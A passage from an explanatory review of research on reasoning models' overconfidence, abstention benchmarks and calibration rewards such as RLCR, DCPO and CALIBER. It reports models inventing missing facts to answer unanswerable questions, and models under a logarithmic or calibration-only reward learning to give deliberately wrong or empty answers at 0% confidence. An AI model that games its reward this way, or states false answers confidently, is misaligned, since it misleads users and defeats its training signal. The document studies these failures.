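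The type of confidence measured also matters. Yaldiz and colleagues measured only the final token's probability, which can be close to 1 even if the model expressed a lot of doubt earlier. The other two groups used stated confidence, but Yoon and colleagues had their models assess their certainty first. Damani and colleagues' RLVR model had to give a number straight after answering, which it hadn't been trained to do.

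Reinforcement learning doesn't always raise stated confidence. In Zeng and colleagues' results, it lowered the estimated average confidence of a distilled 32-billion-parameter model on both science questions and competition mathematics.

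## Do reasoning models say so when they do not know the answer?

Reasoning models often don't say when they do not know the answer. In most comparisons from 2025, they were less likely than standard models to point out that a question had no answer. Results from 2026 are more mixed. In one test, two leading models made errors about as often with thinking on as with it off. Most of these studies count how often a model answers correctly, answers wrongly or abstains, and don't measure how confident it is.

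### Questions with no good answer

Suppose a user asks how much prednisone to give a dog that has been prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. A good reply asks for the weight instead of assuming one and stating a dose. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 35,000 questions that a model should likewise not answer with a guess. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and others are subjective, out of date, unclear or missing key information. Three of the 20 datasets are new and consist of mathematics and science problems with everything except the final question deleted.

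Their main measure is abstention recall, the share of these questions on which the model abstains. They define abstention broadly, to include asking for clarification, correcting a false premise or answering with clear caveats. A reply that does not count as abstention therefore answers with no clear sign of doubt, which is close to what a reader would call a confident error, even though the model gives no confidence figure.

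The most useful comparisons are between two reasoning models and the standard models they came from. Accuracy here covers only questions that have answers.

| Model | Accuracy | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct (standard) | 78% | 66% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B (reasoning) | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (standard) | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1-32B (reasoning) | 80% | 43% |

Kirichenko and colleagues summarize this as an average drop of 24%, meaning 24 percentage points. The share of unanswerable questions that the Qwen-based model answered rose from 29% to 57%. Abstention also fell on mathematics and science questions, where reasoning training helps most. The reasoning models often invented the missing information and then used it to solve the problem correctly.

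Part of the drop may come from the test procedure. The researchers let each reasoning model think for up to 4,000 tokens, then closed the chain of thought and added the words "Final Answer" before the model replied. This may have discouraged models from asking for missing information. The judge that classified the replies, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, agreed with human annotators 88% of the time, but they checked it only on replies from two standard models.

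Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewards for correct answers make models less likely to abstain. However, both reasoning models in the table were trained by distillation, so rewards could have affected them only indirectly, through the model that generated their training examples. The study's direct evidence on RLVR comes from the Tülu 3 series, where the final RLVR stage lowered abstention recall slightly, from 53% to 51% in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 67% to 66% in the 70-billion-parameter model.

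With more thinking tokens, s1.1 became more accurate, but its abstention recall stayed flat on one set of mathematics problems and fell on another. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. The reasoning chains often contained doubts that the final answers left out. When the judge read the chain as well as the answer, it found more abstentions, including more on questions the model should have answered. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise concludes that reasoning models detect internally that a problem can't be solved but don't say so.

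Both kinds of model abstained more often when a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's question) described when to abstain, and unnecessary abstention increased little. So at least some of the failures come from default behavior that can be improved without changing the models' weights.

### The "hallucination tax"

Because Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) ran the training themselves, *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* gives cleaner evidence about the effect of rewards. They applied RLVR to four models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. They then tested the models on unanswerable questions, instructing them in the prompt to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer.

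One test question is adapted from a problem about consecutive positive integers on a blackboard. Someone erases one of them, the average of the rest is 35 7/17, and the task is to find the erased number. In the original, the integers start at 1, but the researchers deleted that condition, so the question no longer has a single answer. Erasing 7 from the numbers 1 to 69 leaves the right average, and so does erasing 37 from the numbers 27 to 44. The trained model assumed that there were 18 integers and answered 37.

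Shi and colleagues found that all four models they tested refused unanswerable questions less often after reasoning training, a loss they call the hallucination tax. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, refused 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterward. The drop of more than 80% that they highlight is relative to refusal rates that were already low, since all the models answered most of the unanswerable questions before training.

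The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded "I don't know" on those. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

| Test | RLVR | RLVR with 10% unanswerable problems |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals: unanswerable word problems | 8% | 85% |
| Refusals: altered competition problems | 2% | 90% |
| Refusals: unanswerable factual questions | 9% | 99% |
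| Accuracy: GSM8K | 90% | 85% |
| Accuracy: MATH-500 | 72% | 72% |
| Accuracy: AMC 2023 (competition mathematics) | 57% | 50% |

The change worked about as well for the other two larger models. It had little effect on the smallest one until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training data.

Shi and colleagues interpret the 99% as a sign that the model had learned to recognize the limits of its knowledge, even outside mathematics. But every factual question in that test was unanswerable, and the tests with answerable questions covered only mathematics. A model that refused every factual question would therefore score 100%. To rule out this possibility, they would have needed to include factual questions that the model could answer.

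The modified reward may also explain the lost accuracy. Suppose a problem has a 10% chance of being unanswerable, and the model has a 5% chance of solving it if it is answerable. Refusing earns 0.10 on average, and trying earns 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. So the model earns more by refusing hard problems, including ones it would sometimes have solved. Mislabelled examples could also have reduced accuracy. Two of the researchers checked samples of the altered problems and found that about 13% were not properly unanswerable.

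### Do some training recipes cause more factual errors?

Most questions people ask have answers, but a model may not know them. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared 12 reasoning models with non-reasoning versions on SimpleQA and TriviaQA in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, grouping them by how their developers had trained them. The changes below are in percentage points.

| Reasoning training | Models | Change in SimpleQA accuracy | Change in TriviaQA accuracy |
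|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training, then reinforcement learning | 4 | +0.6 to +4.7 | +2.2 to +4.0 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 3 | −3.8 to +0.6 | −29.9 to −5.6 |
| Supervised training only (distillation) | 5 | −5.0 to +0.1 | −16.0 to +1.7 |

Yao and colleagues conclude that the full training recipe reduces hallucination and that either half alone increases it. They define hallucination as a wrong answer and didn't count abstentions separately, so their results show what the models got right, not whether they said when they didn't know.

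The groups also have different baselines. Three of the four models with the full recipe are compared with a chat model or with their own non-thinking mode, while the models in the other two groups are compared with versions labeled as base models in the paper. The choice of baseline can change the direction of a result. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was about 1 point less accurate on TriviaQA than the base model here, but about 1 point more accurate than the standard model in Yoon and colleagues' test. GLM-Z1-32B, the one full-recipe model compared with a base model, improved slightly on both tests, which supports the conclusion but is only one case.

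Some of the largest drops in score have little to do with confidence. DeepMath-Zero, which had only reinforcement learning, fell from 54.5% to 34.4% on TriviaQA. In 15% of its wrong outputs on that test, it kept repeating a flawed thought. A model that loops until it runs out of space is marked wrong, but it doesn't mislead anyone because it gives no answer.

Yao and colleagues also measured calibration on TriviaQA for four of the models, using agreement among ten sampled answers as the confidence score. ECE fell from 0.146 to 0.120 for GLM-Z1-32B and rose for the other three, most sharply for Qwen3-14B (from 0.110 to 0.183). They also report that probes recovered less information about correctness from the models with only half the recipe. But nine of the ten published probe accuracies are identical to the models' TriviaQA accuracies, which suggests a copying error, so these figures can't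 support that claim. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey from January 2026, still describes the effect of the full recipe as debated.

### Why accuracy tests reward guessing

RLVR doesn't reward a model for abstaining, and neither do most public tests. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues from OpenAI and Georgia Tech argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this is a main reason models keep guessing.

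Their explanation starts with pretraining. Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the theory predicts that a base model will give wrong dates for at least about 20% of birthdays. Calibration doesn't prevent this, because a base model can spread its probability sensibly over many dates and still produce a wrong one when it has to pick.

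Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in such cases. But tests that score only accuracy reward guessing over abstaining, as RLVR does. Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used tests and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, may still score "I don't know" below a fairly good answer that contains fabrications. The researchers also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

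The remedy they propose is to charge for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs c points. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p)c

This is above zero only when p is greater than c / (1 + c). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, the test should therefore set

c = t / (1 − t)

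The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75%, and 9 points for 90%. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 points for 75%, but that corresponds to a threshold of about 67%.) At the 90% threshold, a model with a 95% chance of being right gains an average of 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points by answering. With an 80% chance, its average score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so it should abstain.

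Several school and university entrance exams have used penalties like this. Kalai and colleagues want test designers to state the threshold in the instructions of the main tests instead of creating another test for hallucination. If the threshold is hidden, either a cautious model or one that guesses more can look better, depending on the threshold the grader had in mind. Stating the threshold lets one model do well at every level by adjusting when it abstains.

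The rule works only if the model's confidence roughly matches its chance of being right. Damani and colleagues' RLVR model answered 63% of HotpotQA questions correctly but stated nearly 100% confidence every time. If it acted on that confidence under a 90% threshold, where a wrong answer loses 9 points, it would answer every question and average 0.63 − 0.37 × 9 = −2.7 points per question. A model that never answered would score zero. New scoring would expose this failure, but fixing it would still require a change in training.

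The argument also doesn't establish how much of the problem comes from test scores. The mathematics shows that guessing maximizes accuracy, but not how strongly developers train for those tests or how much less their models would guess if the scoring changed. A developer could also train a model to guess when a prompt looks like an exam and abstain otherwise.

### How o3 made more errors than o1

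In April 2025, OpenAI published a system card (a report on a model's tests and risks) for two new reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. It includes results from PersonQA, a test that asks for publicly available facts about people. The first two rows below are OpenAI's figures. The other rows are calculated from those figures, assuming the model abstained whenever its reply was neither right nor wrong.

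| PersonQA | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| Wrong | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| Abstained | 37% | 8% | 16% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions answered | 25% | 36% | 57% |
| Points per 100 questions, penalty of 1 | 31 | 26 | −12 |
| Points per 100 questions, penalty of 9 | −97 | −238 | −396 |

The error rate of o3 was twice that of the older o1, and the result became a well-known example of reasoning models getting worse. But o3 also got more questions right, and OpenAI explained that it "tends to make more claims overall". For every 100 questions, o3 answered 29 more than o1, getting 12 more right and 17 more wrong. It is the better model on accuracy alone, but if wrong answers are penalized, o1 scores higher once the threshold for answering rises above about 41%. The prompt didn't mention a penalty, and the models might have abstained more if it had.

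Because o1 is also a reasoning model, comparing it with o3 can't show the effect of reasoning training. The difference between them was smaller on SimpleQA, where o1 answered 44% of questions wrong and o3, which almost never abstained, answered 51% wrong.

Han and colleagues found that o3's stated confidence on Humanity's Last Exam had a much lower calibration error than that of models tested earlier. A model can state more realistic probabilities but also become less willing to abstain, because it can still answer when its confidence is low. Kalai and colleagues note that the exam's accuracy score also gives no credit for abstaining. The lower calibration error may be partly due to o3's higher accuracy, since an overconfident model's calibration error shrinks when it gets more answers right.

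### Error rates in newer models

OpenAI's later models made fewer errors, though the decline wasn't steady. BrainAI Pro's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a secondary account of an OpenAI post, reports that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less, particularly when reasoning, but gives no figures. AIgazine, another secondary source, cites the GPT-5.2 system card, which measured the share of replies with at least one major error on prompts resembling real ChatGPT conversations. The share was 7.3% for GPT-5 Thinking, 8.8% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 5.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. All three are reasoning models, and successive generations differ in their training data and much else, so these changes can't be credited to reasoning training. The figures also aren't comparable with PersonQA results, because PersonQA's questions are harder for a model that relies on memory.

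Anthropic's results from April 2026 indicate that Claude Mythos Preview often abstains on questions it finds hard. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of the system card, describes a test with questions in 12 languages about subjects that had a Wikipedia article in only one language. The model answered 12.1% of them wrong, the lowest rate among the models compared, and answered "unsure" on 55.2%. If the remaining 32.7% were right, 27% of the answers it gave were wrong. The model kept its wrong answers down by answering less than half of the questions, and these counts are not enough to support the summary's description of it as well calibrated. On SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, it got 70.2% right, so it avoided many errors on that test by knowing the answer. On questions with false premises, its honesty rate was 80%, up from 76% for Claude Opus 4.6.

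### Separating knowledge from abstention

A model can reduce its errors by knowing more or by abstaining more, and a test needs separate counts to tell these apart. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, built one for this purpose at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields. The main score, as Artificial Analysis describes it, rewards right answers, penalizes wrong ones and ignores abstentions:

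index = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

The score runs from −100 to 100. A wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, so this is Kalai and colleagues' rule with a threshold of 50%. A model that is 60% sure still raises its expected score by answering, even though four in ten such answers will be wrong.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right. OpenAI's rate for PersonQA divides by all questions instead. An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions right, gets 30 wrong and abstains on 30:

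| Change | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong / all questions | Wrong / questions not right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 30 | 30 | 30% | 50% |
| Learns 15 answers it used to get wrong | 55 | 15 | 30 | 15% | 33% |
| Abstains on 15 it used to get wrong | 40 | 15 | 45 | 15% | 25% |
| Learns 15 answers it used to abstain on | 55 | 30 | 15 | 30% | 67% |

In the last row, the model answers more questions correctly and makes no additional errors, yet its hallucination rate on the Artificial Analysis measure rises from 50% to 67%. None of these figures would change if the model gave the same wrong answers with 55% confidence instead of 95%, even though it would no longer be making those errors confidently.

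In results from April 2026, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 as the most accurate model, with 57% at its highest effort setting and 56% at the next one down. A reasoning version of xAI's Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, 17%. None of the three most accurate entries was among the three with the lowest hallucination rates. Knowing a lot and abstaining at the right time therefore seem to be fairly separate skills, and a reasoning model can be good at the second. Newer models have come out since, and these rankings change quickly.

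### The same model with thinking on and off

Leaderboards compare models that differ in many ways. *HalluWorld* (2026) offers a more controlled comparison because it tests GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with thinking switched off and at several effort levels. The questions are about a simulated grid world, so the models don't need to recall obscure facts.

| Hallucination rate | Thinking off | Low | Medium | High |
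|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, all questions | 4.8% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.5, causal questions | 24.5% | 25.9% | 25.3% | 24.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, all questions | 7.2% | 8.1% | 7.7% | 8.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, causal questions | 19.7% | 25.0% | 24.0% | 25.9% |

Thinking made almost no difference to GPT-5.5 and made Claude slightly worse overall, mainly because of the questions about cause and effect. On the questions labelled as tests of uncertainty, both models had error rates of about 1% or less in every setting, so thinking made little difference there.

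*PhantomBench* (2026) tested models with questions about invented terms and entities, and reasoning models fabricated answers more often than non-reasoning ones. Reasoning models were more likely to abstain when asked whether something existed, but they failed substantially more often when the question took its existence for granted by asking for a meaning, a date or a place. They seem to be better at checking a premise when asked to, but less likely to check it unprompted.

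More thinking didn't increase fabrication. The open model GPT-OSS-20B fabricated less at medium effort than at low effort, although at medium and high effort it often reached the token limit before it could give any answer, true or false. If longer reasoning isn't the cause, the higher rates in reasoning models could come from their training. The HalluWorld comparison can't test this, because GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 use the same trained weights whether thinking is on or off.

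## Can reasoning training be changed to reduce confident errors?

Developers can reduce overconfidence by rewarding a model for stating accurate confidence as well as for answering correctly. In experiments on models with 1.7 to 30 billion parameters, such rewards lowered calibration error, often by more than half, with little or no loss of accuracy in the best versions. Few of these studies report how often models make confident errors, but published scores from one imply that this rate fell by more than half on the training task. The improvement was smaller and less consistent on unfamiliar tasks.

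### A reward for accurate confidence

Under RLVR, a model earns the same reward whatever confidence it states. Damani and colleagues changed this with a method they call reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model writes its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of what could be wrong with the answer, and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. Its reward is

R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The first term is the ordinary RLVR reward, and the second is the Brier score for that one answer. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is

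p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero only when q equals p, so the model earns most by stating its true chance of being right. For an answer with a 30% chance, the rewards are:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0 |
| 100% | 1 | −1 | −0.40 |

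Under RLVR, all four rows would earn an average of 0.30.

A model could get a perfect Brier score by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence. Under RLCR, that gets a reward of 0, while an honest attempt with probability p of being right gets p² on average, which is positive whenever p is above zero. Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues prove both properties as a theorem. The theorem describes the best behavior under this reward, but doesn't guarantee that training will reach it.

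RLCR still gives a model no reason to abstain. If the checker marks "I don't know" as wrong, that answer earns at most 0, and a guess with 5% confidence earns slightly more on average. The model will keep guessing, but it should label such guesses as unlikely to be right.

### Why a logarithmic penalty can favor wrong answers

The Brier penalty can never exceed 1, and the theorem depends on that limit. The logarithmic score that Bereket and Leskovec used has no such limit: the penalty for a wrong answer grows without bound as stated confidence approaches 100%. If this score replaces the Brier penalty, an honest answer earns an average of

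p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p)

An answer with a 30% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.30 − 0.61 = −0.31. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0, so it is the better choice. With natural logarithms, the deliberately wrong answer is better whenever the model's best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. A larger reward for correct answers would lower this threshold but never bring it to zero.

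Damani and colleagues compared a logarithmic penalty with a Brier penalty in a guessing game. Qwen2.5-7B saw up to five random draws from a set of five options, each with an unknown probability, and had to predict the next draw. The prompt also allowed it to answer "−1" with 0% confidence if it was very unsure. The model trained with the logarithmic penalty gave that answer almost every time, so its accuracy was 0% and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.00. The model trained with the Brier penalty kept guessing and got 34.4% right, with an ECE of 0.02.

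The same failure did not appear on HotpotQA, where the logarithmic version got 59.5% of questions right with an ECE of 0.07. Damani and colleagues think whether it appears depends on the data and the size of the model. The guessing game may also have made the failure more likely by presenting a deliberately wrong answer with no confidence as an easy option. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that the model tries, and a model may rarely try this unless the prompt suggests it.

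### Confident errors after RLCR

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with RLCR on the HotpotQA questions they had used for RLVR.

| Measure | HotpotQA, RLVR | HotpotQA, RLCR | Six other tests, RLVR | Six other tests, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63.0% | 62.1% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| ECE | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Brier score | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

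The small difference in accuracy on HotpotQA is well within the margin of error of about 3 points for each model. The RLCR model's confidence levels covered the whole range, and many were between 40% and 80%.

The study doesn't report a confident-error rate, but its other figures limit what it could be. With a 90% threshold, the rate on HotpotQA was about 37% after RLVR and at most about 13% after RLCR. A perfectly calibrated model would be wrong on at most 10% of its answers above the threshold, and the RLCR model's ECE of 0.03 allows extra errors on at most 3% of all questions.

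The Brier score gives a looser limit for the other six tests. Each wrong answer given with at least 90% confidence adds at least 0.81 to the total, so RLCR's average of 0.21 means it made such errors on at most 26% of questions. After RLVR, the rate of such errors was about 46%. RLCR's true rates could be much lower than either limit.

In many of the earlier comparisons, confident errors became rarer mainly because the model made fewer errors. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model made about as many errors as the RLVR model but stated lower confidence in them. For example, when asked who won the Jerlov Award in 2018, both models gave a wrong name, but the RLCR model stated 25% confidence and the RLVR model stated 100%. The RLCR model's written analysis was poor, because it claimed that reliable sources didn't have the information when the model hadn't looked anything up, but a reader who saw the 25%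 would still have known to check the name.

### How much comes from the reward itself?

The RLCR model was trained with a different reward from the RLVR model, and it also writes an analysis before stating its confidence. To separate the two effects, Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip the analysis. Its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09 on HotpotQA and from 0.21 to 0.26 on the other tests, still far below the RLVR model's. Adding the analysis alone had done little for the RLVR model, so most of the improvement comes from the reward. Skipping the analysis also uses less compute, because it shortened the average HotpotQA response from 249 tokens to 113, compared with 92 for the RLVR model.

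As an alternative to changing RLVR, Damani and colleagues trained a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B to predict whether the RLVR model's answers were right. This worked nearly as well as RLCR on HotpotQA, with an ECE of 0.07 and an AUROC of 0.66. On the other tests, its ECE was 0.24, close to RLCR's, but its AUROC was only 0.58, so it was much worse than RLCR at picking out wrong answers. This approach also requires running two large models instead of one.

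After training on mathematics problems, RLCR and the second model both had an ECE of 0.10 on three mathematics tests, but the second model did better on AUROC, with 0.78 against 0.67. The RLCR model's analyses of its mathematics were often generic and rarely mentioned particular steps, so the researchers had DeepSeek-R1 write better analyses for 500 solutions and trained the model on these before RLCR. This raised RLCR's AUROC to 0.78.

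This extra stage lowered average accuracy on five tests outside mathematics to 43.8%, compared with 50.9% after RLCR alone. The model often worked out the right answer and then put an unrelated number in the space for the final answer. Adding a warning about this to the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%, so most of the loss came from a formatting habit rather than lost knowledge.

Rewarding abstention was less effective for calibration. One version of the training gave half a point for "I don't know", so abstaining raised the expected reward only when the model's chance of being right was below 50%. When the researchers told this model never to abstain, its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.31. A reward with a single cut-off trains the model to judge whether its chance of being right is above or below 50%, but not to distinguish 60% from 95%.

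### Does the extra reward cost accuracy?

Ma and colleagues argue that a single reward for accuracy and calibration makes a model worse at solving problems, because the two goals can require opposite changes to its weights. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with RLVR, which rewards only accuracy, and with RLCR, which also rewards calibration. On the 2024 AIME, accuracy was 40.0% after RLVR and 32.8% after RLCR.

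That is the largest drop among the five mathematics tests. With a prompt that asked for confidence, average accuracy was 57.4% for RLVR and 56.5% for RLCR, and the RLCR model did better on three of the five tests. But the RLVR model had not trained with that prompt, and with its usual one it averaged 60.4%, which widens its lead from about 1 point to about 4. The 4-point gap is fairer to RLVR as a way of training models to solve problems, while the 1-point gap is closer to a comparison of two models that both have to state their confidence.

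The RLCR model did worse on the two AIME tests, the hardest of the five, possibly because its reward formula gives little reward for improving at problems the model can rarely solve. If the model states its confidence honestly, raising its chance of solving a problem from 5% to 10% increases its average reward from 0.0025 to 0.01, a gain of 0.0075, compared with 0.05 under RLVR. Raising the chance from 90% to 95% gains 0.0925 under RLCR and 0.05 under RLVR. Standard GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, which would cancel some of this effect, so the reward formula may explain only part of the drop in performance.

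### Separate rewards for reasoning and confidence

Ma and colleagues propose Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO) as a remedy. The model writes its reasoning and answer first, then a marker, then its confidence. Training adjusts the tokens before the marker according to whether the answer is right, and the tokens after it according to how close the confidence is to a target. A poor confidence figure therefore can't make a good chain of thought less likely.

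The target for each attempt is halfway between its own result and the success rate of all eight attempts at the same problem:

target = 0.5 × (share of attempts that are right) + 0.5 × c

If three of eight attempts are right, the group's success rate is 37.5%, so the target is about 69% for the right attempts and 19% for the wrong ones. The group's success rate measures how hard the problem is for the model and varies less by chance than a single result. Including the attempt's own result rewards the model for distinguishing good solutions from bad ones to the same problem.

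These are the results for three models, averaged over the five mathematics tests. Each cell gives accuracy, then ECE.

| Model | RLVR | RLCR | DCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4%, 0.372 | 56.5%, 0.139 | 60.8%, 0.128 |
| Qwen3-14B | 64.3%, 0.217 | 59.8%, 0.140 | 64.5%, 0.135 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 14.1%, 0.550 | 10.6%, 0.334 | 14.1%, 0.315 |

All three models were more accurate after DCPO than after RLCR, but their ECE was only slightly lower. On three coding tests with Qwen3-8B, average accuracy was 51.4% after RLVR, 48.2% after RLCR and 51.5% after DCPO, and ECE was 0.287, 0.186 and 0.175 respectively. So DCPO improves on RLCR mainly by keeping the accuracy of RLVR. DCPO may also be better at giving correct answers higher confidence than incorrect ones, since its AUROC on MATH-500 was 0.861, compared with 0.782 for RLCR.

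A version of DCPO that used only each attempt's own result, as RLCR does, had an accuracy of 58.7% and an ECE of 0.138. Its ECE was almost the same as RLCR's, so separating the rewards seems to help accuracy but not calibration. Using only the group's success rate kept accuracy at 60.5% but raised ECE to 0.209. Every attempt at a problem then has the same target, so training doesn't reward the model for lowering its confidence when a particular solution goes wrong.

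The DCPO reward is also flawed because it uses the absolute difference between confidence and target, which isn't a proper scoring rule. Suppose a model solves 70% of a group of similar problems and can't tell which of its answers are right. The targets are 85% for right answers and 35% for wrong ones. If the model states 70%, its average penalty is 0.7 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.21. If it states 85%, the penalty is 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.15, so the reward favors a confidence that is 15 points too high. When the success rate is below 50%, the reward favors a confidence that is too low. Ma and colleagues prove that their method leads to accurate confidence, but the proof assumes a proper scoring rule, so it doesn't cover the reward they used. Squaring the difference would remove this bias.

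Even with DCPO, the Llama model remained overconfident. Its ECE was 0.315. It got 14% of the problems right, so underconfidence can account for at most 0.14 of that error, and the rest must come from overconfidence.

Damani and colleagues also tried a form of separation. They trained only the analysis and confidence of their finished RLVR model, leaving the reasoning and answer alone. Accuracy on HotpotQA stayed at 62.0% and ECE fell to 0.08, but AUROC was only 0.53, compared with 0.69 for RLCR. They suspect that an RLVR model is a poor starting point because its outputs vary too little. DCPO trains the model to reason and to state its confidence at the same time, which may be why it didn't have this problem.

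Applying the same calibration reward to the whole response, without a reward for correctness, reduced the model's accuracy to 0% because it learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence. Any calibration reward therefore needs to be either combined with a reward for correctness or prevented from influencing the answer.

### Confidence before and after reasoning

DCPO uses one number to represent both how likely the model is to solve this kind of problem and whether this particular solution is right. *CALIBER*, from Cohere Labs, separates the two by having the model state its confidence before it starts reasoning and again after it answers. The initial confidence can depend only on the problem, so its target is the share of all attempts at that problem that succeed. The final confidence can also depend on the solution, so its target is 100% if the answer is right and 0% if it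 is wrong. If three of eight attempts are right, the initial target is 37.5% for all eight, and the final target is 100% for the three right attempts and 0% for the other five.

The penalty for missing each target is the squared difference, so this avoids the bias in DCPO's reward. The difference between the two figures is also useful. A drop from 80% to 30%, for example, would show that the model expected to solve the problem but ran into difficulty.

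The researchers compared this method with several others. All started from the same trained model and used the same reinforcement learning algorithm. On mathematics problems, the 7-billion-parameter version's ECE was 52.5% lower than that of the best method with a single confidence figure, and its accuracy was within 2.1 points of the most accurate method's. A 30-billion-parameter version also had the lowest ECE on these problems, though other methods matched or beat it on Brier score and AUROC. On tests unlike the training problems, *CALIBER* reports the best ECE and Brier score on GPQA and TriviaQA, but not on SimpleQA.

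### Starting with a wider range of confidence

All of these methods learn from the model's own attempts, which is a problem if the model almost never states low confidence. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B a large set of mathematics problems and sampled ten responses to each problem. The models stated confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of the responses, and their stated confidence clustered at a few high values even when the answer was wrong.

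Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving a certain kind of problem. It states 95% confidence in 98% of its attempts and 30% in the other 2%. The lower figure earns a much better reward, but about 85% of groups of eight attempts won't contain it at all, so training can't learn from it there. Wang and colleagues show that the average push towards a confidence value is

probability of stating it × (its expected reward − average reward)

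In this example, the push towards 30% is about 0.008. If the model stated each value half the time, the push would be about 0.106, or 13 times as large. Training can still correct the model eventually, but progress is slow at first.

When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR on mathematics problems, ECE fell but AUROC didn't rise, which means the model became less confident without getting better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath, a hard test, than on MATH-500, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

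Other experiments with the same model partly conflict with this. In Ma and colleagues' mathematics tests, RLCR raised the AUROC of Qwen3-8B from 0.609 to 0.753. Damani and colleagues found a smaller increase on HotpotQA, from 0.53 to 0.58, and ECE stayed fairly high there at 0.23. On their six other tests, however, AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.71. Narrow starting confidence seems to be an obstacle, but it doesn't always prevent a model from learning to rank its answers.

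Wang and colleagues propose CalibSFT, a stage of supervised training before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each problem and replace the confidence in each response with a target halfway between the problem's success rate and the response's own result, as in DCPO. On many problems, the model got every attempt right or every attempt wrong, so 61% of the targets are exactly 0% or 100%. To avoid teaching the model only these extremes, the researchers select equal numbers of responses for each target value.

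Wrong answers are the best examples of when to state low confidence, but ordinary supervised training on them would also teach the model to copy the mistakes. CalibSFT therefore trains the model on the confidence figure in every response, but on the reasoning and answer only when they are right.

Wang and colleagues report that this stage improved calibration and AUROC for five reinforcement learning methods, including RLCR and DCPO, across 16 tests, while accuracy stayed similar. Xi and colleagues had already shown that supervised training on better confidence numbers can make stated confidence more accurate. CalibSFT adds evidence that such training also helps prepare a model for reinforcement learning.

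### Adjusting the probability of the decision

A model uses extra tokens to state its confidence, which can be a drawback in software that makes many quick decisions, such as a content filter. Yaldiz and colleagues found that RLVR leaves the probability of the decision token, such as "safe" or "unsafe", close to 1 because the token mostly repeats the conclusion of the reasoning. They trained this probability instead of a stated confidence.

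Their method uses the RLVR reward for every token except the decision. If the decision is right, training pushes its probability towards 100%. If it is wrong, training pushes all the options towards equal probability, such as 50% each when there are two. The researchers didn't set a lower target for the wrong decision because that could make the model reason towards one decision and then output another.

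The table compares this with RLVR and with supervised training on the correct labels, for the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. Each cell gives accuracy, then ECE.

| Test | RLVR | Adjusted RLVR | Supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 83.8%, 0.148 | 82.4%, 0.106 | 81.3%, 0.060 |
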